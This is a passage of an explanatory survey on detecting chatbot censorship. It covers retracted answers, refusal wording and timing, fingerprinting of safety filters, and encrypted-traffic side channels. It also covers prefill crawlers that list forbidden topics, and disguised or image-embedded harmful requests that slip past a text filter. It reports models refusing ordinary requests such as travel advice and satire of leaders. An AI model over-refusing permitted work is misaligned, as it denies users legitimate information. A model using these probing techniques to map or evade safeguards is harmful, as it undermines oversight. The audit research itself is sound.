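In a Baidu-Chat example from the same slides, the screen showed one sentence about Mao's Cultural Revolution, but the device received a whole essay. The essay is mostly a bland summary that credits Mao with turning China into a more modern and industrial society. It also says that Mao consolidated power and that the Party became more authoritarian. Those lines may have triggered the filter, but it may equally have reacted to the subject, regardless of the views expressed.

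### Links, flags and tags

The traffic also contained search results. Kimi returned 27 links per question on average, Baidu-Chat about 24, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5. Of the 33 sites that appeared most often across the services, 7 are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

A Wikipedia link in DeepSeek's search results is more likely to be a sign of a sensitive question than the thing the rule forbids. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 cases in which its search had returned a Wikipedia page, but 27 of those blocks came while the answer was arriving, and only one came directly after the search. If the address itself were forbidden, the block should have come before the answer started. Qwen also retrieved Wikipedia pages, but blocked only about 9% of those cases.

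The effect of searching in general is harder to determine. DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. For Kimi, the figures were 91% and 67%. Perhaps searching led the models to include names and events in their drafts that they would otherwise have left out. But the services controlled when to search, and DeepSeek did so only about 15% of the time, so it may have searched mainly for questions it was less likely to answer anyway. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, answering 95% of questions after a search and 80% without one. Isolating the effect would require asking the same questions with search switched on and off.

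Some of the traffic consists of the provider's internal labels. Doubao attaches a risk number from 0 to 13, and every block carried a 1, 5, 6 or 13. Baidu-Chat has a safety field that is usually 0 or 1 but becomes 2 when the page suggests a change of topic. These values show that both systems distinguish more than "allowed" and "forbidden", but we can only guess what each number means. Doubao's field is named "inner_risk_process_type", which could refer to how the system handles a message rather than to the message's topic.

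Qwen's topic tags are easier to read but possibly less revealing. The most common were Politics, Censorship and Technology. Qwen produced them after it had finished answering, and for questions it had not blocked, so a tag can't be the reason for a block. The tags may only help organize a user's chats.

The warnings that Qwen sometimes briefly shows over an answer that stays on the screen can be similarly misleading. Ablove and colleagues traced these warnings to an error in a separate request, which normally fetches suggested follow-up questions. A suggested question that the user never saw could therefore have triggered the filter.

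Providers can remove leaks like these at any time, and the team warns in its slides that they may not last. The services have also changed. Baidu-Chat, for instance, began to host DeepSeek's models, so a repeat of the study would test a different model on the same website.

### DeepSeek's deletions, 2025 to 2026

Journalists noticed DeepSeek's retractions before researchers measured them. In January 2025, Li put the same questions to the chatbot in English and Chinese (*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, 2025). In English, DeepSeek wrote answers of roughly 660 to 800 words on Taiwan's status, the camps in Xinjiang and the history of Tibet, and deleted them within seconds of finishing. In Chinese, it called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and the camps vocational training centers, and Li reported no deletion of those replies.

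DeepSeek deleted answers more often in English than in Chinese, more likely because its Chinese drafts already followed the official line and gave the filter nothing to remove than because its rules for English were stricter. A retraction happens when the model writes something that the filter blocks. If a company trained its model to follow the content policy perfectly, users would see no retractions, and observers would lose this evidence even though the policy had not changed.

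Li asked four more questions about Taiwan in English. DeepSeek deleted its answer about political parties but left those about elections, diplomatic ties and a possible conflict. The deletion could reflect a rule about parties, but given the measurements of March 2025, chance variation between drafts looks at least as likely an explanation.

The trigger is easier to identify in a case from later in 2025. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request to DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. DeepSeek named several scientists, but the whole text vanished when the letters "Liu" appeared, presumably the start of Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. The question was innocuous, and the earlier names had stayed on screen until those letters were added. This is about as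 close to a controlled experiment as an observer can get from the screen alone, although the server may have generated more text than the user had seen.

Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on around 30 topics with more than 100 prompts, and reported nearly identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. That seems to conflict with the language differences that Li and the NDSS study found. Part of the explanation may be that they counted different things. A refusal before the answer, a deletion after it and a recital of the official position are three different events in a traffic recording, but they are the same result to a reader checking whether the chatbot gave reliable information. The chatbot versions also changed between the studies.

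A small check from November 2026 found that DeepSeek still deletes text. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) tested nine models, four of them Chinese, with six questions about feminism in China, asked in Spanish and Chinese. Text appeared and then disappeared in two cases. One was DeepSeek's response to a question in Spanish about the removal of feminist posts and accounts from Weibo and similar platforms.

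DeepSeek now displays the model's reasoning as it works, and the testers saved the page a few seconds after sending the question. The model had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including an academic article and a South China Morning Post report. It had begun to summarize them, writing that China's internet regulator lists the "promotion of extreme feminism" as a target of its clean-up campaigns. When the testers looked again, all of this had been replaced by a message almost word for word the same as the one users saw in January 2025.

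AIthropology Lab checked the deleted information and found it accurate. The regulator had announced such a campaign in January 2025. DeepSeek's filter therefore removed a correct description of something the government had made public, so its rule cannot be limited to falsehoods or state secrets. One deletion is not enough to tell whether the rule concerns feminism, censorship, criticism of the regulator or some combination of words.

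The test took place on a single night. If each model received each question once in each language, there were 108 answers and two disappearances, too few to estimate how often DeepSeek's answers disappear. The evidence is a saved page, not a traffic recording, so more text may have reached the device than anyone saw. Still, the test adds evidence about displayed reasoning. The NDSS study could not cover this because it tested DeepSeek-V3, which answered without first showing its reasoning. A service that shows reasoning puts more unchecked text on the screen, and that reasoning may mention things the final answer would have left out.

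### Vanishing text outside China's chatbots

Microsoft's Copilot did much the same before DeepSeek became famous. 404 Media's *Microsoft's AI will delete its own answer before your eyes* describes a user asking what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot began a matter-of-fact definition that mentioned buttocks, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and proposed another topic. The rule was presumably about sexual content, and the filter seems to have reacted to words the model needed to answer the question.

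Technical faults can also make answers vanish. On a Microsoft support page, Connell (2026), in *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error*, described a Copilot account in which, in every conversation, the response disappeared as Copilot reached the end of it and an error took its place. Restarting the computer let one answer through before the problem returned. A content policy would hardly behave like that, so the cause was almost certainly a technical fault. If the user had been asking about politics, the same fault could have looked like censorship. Testers can check for this by asking a few harmless questions in the same session and seeing whether those answers survive.

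Error messages don't always distinguish a refusal from a malfunction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reproduces a log in which an AI agent was explaining, in English, research on DeepSeek's censorship. The explanation broke off and was followed by a one-sentence refusal in Chinese that suggested another question. The log then recorded "An unknown error occurred". The sudden switch to Chinese suggests a canned refusal from a separate filter, but a program that sorted events by error status would have classified it as a malfunction. The unfinished explanation also stayed in the log, presumably because there was no chat page to remove it.

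Testing a model directly, without the chat app, can produce results that differ sharply from what app users see. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on hundreds of politically sensitive questions that the testing company Vals AI put to Chinese, American and other models. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and pointed to documentation by the United Nations and others. If a company put such a model behind a strict output filter, users would see many retractions.

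Outsiders can investigate this division of labor in DeepSeek's case because anyone can download its R1 model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 as a case study and finds censorship in both the model's training and the server's filters. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders usually can't see the boundary between the two. A retraction is one of the few events that reveals it, because the draft answer and the decision to remove it reach the user separately.

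Most measurements of chatbot censorship have not recorded retractions. A study in PNAS Nexus, summarized by Euronews (2026), tested chatbots from China and elsewhere on more than 100 questions about Chinese politics and flagged refusals and inaccurate answers as possible censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that tracks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's moderation over time, but it uses their APIs, so it cannot record answers being deleted from a web page. Nothing comparable to the NDSS study seems to have been published on Copilot, ChatGPT or any other large American service, so outsiders cannot say how often these services withdraw text or whether their output filters are as erratic as the Chinese ones.

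## What do the wording and timing of a refusal reveal?

Most refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," arrive without a draft answer to compare them with. An ordinary user then has two pieces of evidence, the wording of the message and the time it took to arrive. Both are better evidence of which component refused than of the rule behind the refusal. Knowing the component is still useful because a model can be less consistent than the Chinese services' input filters and may answer a question it refused a moment earlier.

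### Errors, canned messages and generated refusals

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sorted refusals into three types:

- An error refusal is an error message, related to moderation, that arrives in place of any answer.
- A canned refusal is one whose exact text came back at least n times. The team counted repetitions because outsiders can't see whether a message was preset.
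- A generated refusal is any other refusal.

They assumed that the first two types come from a filter outside the model and the third from the model's training.

The researchers gave 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel the same request, "Tell me about [Person X]", for 2,371 political figures. They asked in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. A separate language model compared every reply with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Of the 156,486 replies, roughly 5,200 (3.3%) were refusals.

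Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini produced error refusals. Canned refusals came from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. All the models produced some generated refusals, but YandexGPT, Qwen and the French model Mistral produced many more than the rest.

The team also ran Gemini twice, once with its adjustable filters off and once at their default setting, and got far more errors at the default setting. This is good evidence that the errors came from filters, but the test is imperfect because the two runs used different versions of Gemini.

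Identically worded refusals suggest a filter, because a filter that inserts a stored message uses the same words every time, while a model's wording is partly random. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long and the model has a 90% chance of producing the usual token at each step. It will write the usual sentence about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the chance that ten refusals all use that sentence is less than one in a billion.

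This reasoning fails if training has made the model almost certain to refuse with one particular sentence. If the model picks each token of that sentence with 99.9% probability, ten refusals in a row will match about 82% of the time, and an observer could easily mistake the model for a filter. DeepSeek's reply about Liu Xiaobo is hard to classify for this reason. It included an apology and described DeepSeek's model as an assistant created "to be helpful and harmless". That sounds like a stock message, but Noels and colleagues did not list DeepSeek among the models with canned refusals. An observer could also mistake a filter for a model if the filter rotates among so many stored messages that each one stays below the threshold n.

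Some replies are hard to recognize as refusals. When asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT answered in Russian that many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that there were two, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the evaluating model marked this as a refusal too. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that some generated refusals may occur because the model does not know the person. The 3.3% therefore probably includes replies unrelated to a content policy.

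The reason given in a refusal is also not necessarily the real one. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes an audit in which researchers asked models to repeat passages. GPT-4.1 declined some, saying they were too long. When the researchers shortened these passages, it repeated some but still refused others as too long. The researchers also found that GPT-5 could return both refusals in ordinary prose and structured flags or error codes.

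The type assigned to a refusal also depends on what the observer can see. Someone who has only the chat app may classify a refusal as canned when a developer, who receives the status code, would classify it as an error. Both types still suggest a filter.

### How long a refusal takes

Timing can help when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a request and its reply take 0.1 seconds in total to cross the network, and the input filter takes another 0.1 seconds. The model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. A full answer has 400 tokens.

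| What happens | First text | Last text | How the text arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocks the request | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | All at once |
| The model writes a 40-token refusal | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | Piece by piece |
| An output filter interrupts after 200 tokens | 0.7 s | 4.7 s | Piece by piece, then a fixed message |
| The model completes its answer | 0.7 s | 8.7 s | Piece by piece |

If the service instead held back the whole answer until an output filter had checked it, the user would wait almost nine seconds and then receive a canned refusal. A long silence followed by a short fixed message could therefore mean that the model wrote an answer and the filter blocked it.

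Delays are harder to interpret on real services. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the total delay combines the time taken by the input filter, the model and the output filter, and published figures for filter models range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. With the slowest of these, an input block in the example would arrive after about 1.5 seconds, which is also when the generated refusal ends on the faster service. An observer therefore needs to know how long a service normally takes before inferring much from its delays.

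Even a service's normal speed varies. Network delay changes from minute to minute, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that users share the scheduling system, the memory and the filters, so one user's heavy request can slow down another's. Some services also keep earlier work in a cache. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, a request that resembles an earlier one can get a much faster reply. A question may therefore appear to hit an input filter on the second attempt only because the service has already processed it once. (McDonald and Bar Or added random spaces to their own repeated questions to reduce this effect.)

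Hidden reasoning can distort the timing even more. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and some services don't display it. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 hidden tokens add 20 seconds. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking request that triggered tens of thousands of them. If a model thinks for 20 seconds and then writes a one-line refusal, it looks to the user much like an output filter rejecting a finished answer.

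A very fast refusal may be unrelated to content. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that rejects overlong requests before its model processes them, to save time and computing power. Someone who pasted in a long political document could mistake the length limit for a political rule.

Whether a refusal streams in or arrives all at once is probably more informative than the total time it takes, because a slow network does not usually turn a stream into a single block. This clue is weaker when a service releases text in chunks, as Microsoft's does by default, because a 40-token refusal from the model may fit into one chunk and arrive all at once, like a canned one.

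### Using several signals together

Because each clue can mislead, it makes sense to combine them. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, compared how AI systems responded to ordinary requests and to requests that a filter would probably block, using status codes and other technical details of the response, its wording and its timing. On new requests, their method distinguished filter blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. (F1 is high only if a method finds most of the blocks and raises few false alarms.)

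*Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, the security company that carried out the study with Lancaster University, describes 162 test systems that combined nine filters, six ways of presenting a block and three models. The researchers' method detected a filter in all of them and raised no false alarms on systems without one. Using only the technical details of the responses, the researchers detected a filter in 67% of the test systems, because some blocks looked like normal replies at that level. A language model that judged only the text detected 86%, but also reported a filter in a third of the systems that had none.

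Timing was the least reliable of the three signals. An unfiltered model sometimes gives a shorter reply to a malicious request, and shorter replies finish sooner, so a faster response can wrongly suggest a filter. Mindgard therefore treats timing as supporting evidence.

The near-perfect results apply to systems the researchers built themselves, where they knew the right answer. On a commercial chatbot, nobody outside the company can check whether the method is correct. The test requests also concerned attacks on the model and toxic language, so it is unclear how well the method would work on political subjects, where a model may give an evasive answer instead of a clear refusal.

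### The filter's share of refusals

A provider knows the exact text of its filter's canned refusal, so it can tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. The provider, or an independent tester who runs the whole system, can count the filter's refusals by searching for that text and then count the model's refusals among the remaining replies.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used this method to calculate a filter's share of all refusals:

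share = filter refusals / (filter refusals + model refusals)

They placed one text filter in front of two models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. The three percentages in the title come from changing what the filter could read:

- **0%:** The harmful request was inside an image, and the filter could read only text. It blocked nothing, so every refusal came from the model.
- **45%:** The request was text, but in a disguised form. In one test, the filter blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34 of the others, which gives 28/62, or 45%. Across four such tests, the share ranged from 41% to 45%.
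- **99%:** The testers gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise. It blocked 98 of 100, and the model had almost nothing left to refuse. A filter in real use would not have this information.

A report that gave only the total number of refusals could make very different systems look alike. In another comparison, one system refused 100 of 100 requests and a second refused 91. The first system's filter could read images and caused 99 of its refusals. The second system's filter could not read images and caused none, though an outsider who saw only the totals might credit it with all 91.

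The filter's share of the refusals doesn't measure how much the filter changed, because some of the requests it blocked would have failed anyway. Running the same requests without the filter shows how many. In the test with 28 blocks, the model gave 57 harmful answers without the filter and 48 with it, a reduction of 9. In the other three disguised-text tests, the reduction was between 14 and 20, with 28 to 30 blocks each. By that measure, roughly a third to two-thirds of the blocks prevented a harmful answer. These figures are rough because each test had only 100 requests and models don't always answer the same request the same way.

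Filters tend to flag the same requests that models refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that filters and similar monitors flagged harmful requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often when the model refused them as when it answered them. So an observer who correctly identifies a filter block still can't assume that the model would have answered, unless part of an answer appeared first.

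### Recognizing a particular filter

Many companies use filters that anyone can download. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for example, was downloaded more than 335,000 times in March 2025 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. If an observer could identify which filter a chatbot used, they could examine a copy on their own computer instead of learning about it one refusal at a time.

Yang and colleagues showed that a chatbot's refusals can reveal which filter it uses. Each filter wrongly blocks some harmless texts that others would let through. If a chatbot refuses the texts that only one known filter would wrongly block, it probably uses that filter or a close relative. The team counted a match when the chatbot refused these texts at least about 71% as often as the filter did by itself.

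The researchers tested the method on systems built from two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For each model, they made one version without a filter and ten with different filters, then tried to recognize four candidates: WildGuard and three generations of LlamaGuard. When the filter checked the user's request, every identification was correct. The method could also recognize filters that checked the model's answer, with perfect accuracy in some setups.

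Recognizing a filter can reveal more about a content policy than any other method in this section, because the observer can then inspect the filter's categories and behavior. But the method only works if the observer already has a copy of the filter, so a company's private filter would not match any candidate. The method also deliberately counts modified versions as matches. If a company added political topics to LlamaGuard, the observer could still find a match, but their copy would not include those topics.

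### What an eavesdropper can learn

The methods so far involve someone who asks the questions and reads the replies. Other studies, mainly about user privacy, look at third parties who see only encrypted traffic or its effects on shared equipment.

If a chatbot streams one token per message, an eavesdropper can record the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, which depend on the text. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these measurements reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each one up to 100 times, and added 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained programs to pick out the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic.

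For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 98% on a measure where guessing would score about 50%. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. With one type of program, Mistral Large's scores were 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens per message, timing scored slightly higher than sizes, 82% compared with 76%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 was about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The data can't establish this, because the experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, half of all alarms would be wrong if the eavesdropper found one target conversation in ten.

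OpenAI and Microsoft have since made this harder by adding random-length padding to streamed messages, which lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that, even with padding and token grouping, about 70% of the content of medical and legal conversations could be reconstructed on average. Only one of the seven common setups they examined was fully protected.

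These studies expose the user's topic or words, but not the provider's content rules. McDonald and Bar Or chose the topic of money laundering themselves, and their method would work equally well on a chatbot with no content policy.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to studying refusals, because one of its six categories of prompt was "adversarial requests". The others were everyday tasks such as summarizing and writing code. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models that they ran themselves, and could identify the category from the encrypted replies 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

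Their program correctly flagged about 71% of the adversarial requests and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. Adversarial requests made up a sixth of the data, so two-thirds of the flagged requests were adversarial. If only 1 request in 100 were adversarial, the same error rates would make about 10 in 11 flags wrong. A model may also answer an adversarial request, so even a correctly flagged request was not necessarily refused.

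A refusal can also leak through its timing. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied two customers who rent separate AI chips in the same server and share its main memory. While one customer's model writes an answer, it can slow down the other customer's access to that memory, so the second customer can measure how long the answer takes without seeing any of the first customer's traffic.

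If a model's refusals are shorter than its other answers, a short slowdown suggests a refusal. At best, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refused and accepted requests) of 95.5%. It did not work with models whose refusals were as long as their answers, and the researchers could not reliably detect the slowdown on a widely used commercial setup that moved data in short bursts. Even where they could detect it, the measurement failed on about a third of newly started models.

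### Can timing reveal the rule?

None of these studies recovered a content rule from timing alone. A rule connects certain content with a refusal, and timing can show at most that a refusal occurred. Song and colleagues could tell that a neighbor's model had probably refused something, but not what the neighbor had asked. An eavesdropper might infer the topic from message sizes and then check whether the reply was short. With enough conversations, this could show that a service often refuses a certain topic, but it would combine the errors from both inferences. Anyone with an account could get better information by asking the service directly.

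Hackett and Garraghan came closest, since their method also identified the broad types of content that a filter was designed to block. However, they had written the requests themselves and knew what each one contained, and they relied more on wording and technical details than on timing. For an observer who wants to learn the rule, choosing which questions to ask matters more than measuring response times precisely.

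## How many forbidden topics can be found by asking?

An auditor would ideally have a complete list of the topics a model refuses to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) named the task of finding that list "refusal discovery".

### The fewest questions that could work

Suppose an observer has 1,000 candidate topics and knows that a service forbids exactly 36 of them. There are about 1.4 × 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 36 topics from 1,000. If all are equally likely, picking out the right combination takes

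log₂ C(1000, 36) ≈ 220 bits

where C(1000, 36) is the number of combinations. An error-free yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so the observer needs at least 220 of them.

Asking about every topic in turn takes about 1,000 questions. This is inefficient because most of the answers are predictable. If only 3.6% of topics are forbidden, each question provides 0.22 bits on average. A question provides close to a full bit when the chance of a refusal is about even. A message that mentions 19 topics meets this condition, since the chance that all 19 are allowed is about one half (0.964¹⁹). Grouping topics saves questions only because the observer knows that forbidden topics are rare. If every combination of forbidden topics were equally likely, the observer would need 1,000 bits and could do no better than one question per topic.

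Bundling suits keyword filters, which block a message if it contains any listed word. Before chatbots, researchers recovered keyword lists from Chinese search and chat services by submitting many terms and recording which ones the service blocked. But not all censorship relied on keyword lists. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that censors on Chinese social media allowed criticism of the government but silenced collective expression. Later studies, which Rager and colleagues summarize, found that negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship, so a post on a sensitive subject might survive if it was positive.

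Chatbots are harder to test than keyword filters. A model may answer a question that covers several topics but skip the sensitive part, and it may refuse a topic on one occasion but not the next. Suppose again that a service refuses 80% of requests about forbidden topics and, by mistake, 10% of requests about allowed ones. One request per topic would flag about 29 of the 36 forbidden topics, along with 96 allowed ones. Making six requests per topic and requiring at least three refusals would flag about 35 forbidden topics and 15 allowed ones. That would take 6,000 requests, and nearly a third of the flagged topics would still be allowed ones.

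### Letting the model suggest the topics

All of this assumes that the observer already has a list of candidate topics that includes the forbidden ones. Rager and colleagues' Iterated Prefill Crawler gets its candidates from the model. It uses each topic it finds to look for more, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

1. **Collecting candidates.** The researchers write the first words of the model's reply themselves, as if it had begun to list the topics it avoids, and the model continues the list. (Supplying the start of a reply like this is called prefilling.) The first round starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", and each later round starts from a randomly chosen topic that the crawler has already found. The crawler keeps at most ten entries per list, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
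2. **Removing duplicates.** A program translates Chinese entries into English and compares the meaning of each new entry with the earlier ones, using numerical representations of the text. The team set the threshold for a duplicate with the help of 154 pairs that they had labeled by hand.
3. **Testing for refusals.** The model writes six one-sentence requests for help with the topic, then receives them as if a user had sent them. The topic counts as refused if the model declines to write or to answer at least half of them.

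Some duplicates survive the second step because a phrase can look more similar to an unrelated phrase that is equally abstract than to a specific example of the same topic. A language model therefore groups the refused entries into topics at the end.

A single reply in the first step can name ten topics, which is far more information than a yes or no, so the minimum of 220 does not apply. But a model pushed into writing a list will write something, whether or not it refuses those topics. The third step therefore checks the topics without prefilling. The published lists still contain some entries that are not topics. One list includes "None" and an apology for not having learned to answer a question.

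The six-request test can also miss topics that a model refuses only some of the time. If a model refuses 30% of requests about a topic, it will refuse at least three out of six only about a quarter of the time, so the crawler would usually leave that topic off the list.

### Checking the crawler against a known list

If a crawl of a commercial model returns 50 topics, an auditor can test all 50 but can't tell how many others the crawl missed. To measure that, Rager and colleagues chose Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose developers had published its training data, including the examples that taught it what to refuse. Those examples cover 36 topics, which gave the researchers a known list to compare with the crawl's results.

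According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of the 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. The detailed results add up to 30, which matches the stated recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83, so 30 is probably correct.

In a much simpler comparison method, the researchers repeatedly asked the model what it refuses to discuss. This found 28 of the 36 topics with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics related to harm, such as fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. Most of the topics they missed were styles of request, such as asking the model to describe a dream as if it were a person, which are hard to recognize as topics.

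The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer the crawler to plain asking. It also measures only what each method missed. Tulu may refuse topics that its training examples never mentioned, so if the crawler lists a topic that isn't in those examples, it could be either a mistake or something Tulu really does refuse.

### What the crawls found

The crawler did better on a model with hidden restrictions. Rager and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. Direct questions did not reveal the model's restrictions on Chinese politics, but the crawler found refusals on the Chinese political system, human rights, censorship, Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and the COVID-19 pandemic, among other subjects.

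The team also crawled Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the models refused many of the same requests about illegal activities, but Llama and Haiku did not refuse the Chinese political topics. Since DeepSeek's version was built on Llama, its political refusals almost certainly came from DeepSeek's additional training. The crawl can't show whether DeepSeek intended each refusal or the model generalized from a few examples.

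The researchers noticed that DeepSeek's model often skipped its reasoning when it refused, closing the reasoning section immediately after opening it. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and other answers, the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. The others included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official position. Counting only refusals would miss those longer answers, even though they may come from the same training.

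The last crawl was of R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's model that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The full-precision version answered questions about Chinese politics. A compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full version did not, and refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. According to a Perplexity engineer, the company's public API was running the compressed version, while its own tests had used the full one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

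Rager and colleagues present this case as an argument for crawling instead of fixed tests. It supports testing the version that customers use at least as strongly, because any fixed test with a question about Tiananmen would probably have caught the problem if Perplexity had run it on the compressed model.

The method has become harder to apply to leading commercial models. In 2025, Claude's API supported prefilling, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok did not. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it either, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note for software developers. Auditors can still crawl models that they run on their own computers, but this misses any filters that the provider's online service adds. The crawler also finds only topics that a model can name as forbidden, and Rager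 and colleagues point out on the project's website that a model may consistently refuse a topic it cannot name.

Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that the API still labels refusals from Anthropic's safety classifiers by policy area, so nobody needs to crawl to find the rules behind those classifiers.

### Starting from a researcher's own list

Most audits use a list of questions that researchers wrote in advance. These audits can't discover a topic that nobody thought of, but they let researchers ask every model exactly the same questions and compare the results. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the PNAS Nexus study that Euronews summarized, is one of the largest. In it, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. They asked each model every question in 100 separate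 conversations, with the order shuffled.

Pan and Xu drew the questions from three sources. Some concern events that Chinese social media had censored, which Pan had helped identify in the work with King and Roberts. Others concern Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. That evidence ends in 2015, when China blocked the whole Chinese-language site and researchers could no longer tell which pages the censors objected to. The third source was Human Rights Watch's reports on China.

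The Chinese models refused far more often. With questions in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Baidu's censored search engine covers, such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and the 1911 Revolution. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which suggests that the Chinese models are not simply more cautious or less capable. The models may also have learned to avoid sensitive subjects from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have thinned out. All of them refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

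These comparisons make deliberate restriction the most plausible main cause, though Pan and Xu say the comparisons don't prove it. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and the version they tested came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may have made it more open.

The published regulations prohibit broad categories, such as "inciting subversion of national sovereignty", without ranking subjects, but the refusals suggest a ranking. In the study's supplement, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models followed a similar order.

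This differs from what users of DeepSeek's website saw in March 2025, when the service usually removed its answer to a question about who leads China. Pan and Xu used APIs, so they would not have seen the effects of the website's output filter. The two results are compatible if DeepSeek's model answers questions about Xi and the website's filter removes the answers, although the versions may also have differed.

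Besides refusals, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer could result from censorship or from ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge. The automated scoring also matched human judgments only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

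DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. A list of politically sensitive questions would be very unlikely to include one about visiting Mutianyu.

### Criticizing different countries' leaders

An audit can also keep the request the same and change only its target. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did this with political criticism. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, one from Meta and the others from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

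The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It then made seven requests about each target. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence.

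Five repetitions brought the total to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. The Board sent them all in English in March 2026 from an Australian IP address. It switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals probably came from the models.

The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places, and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

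| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

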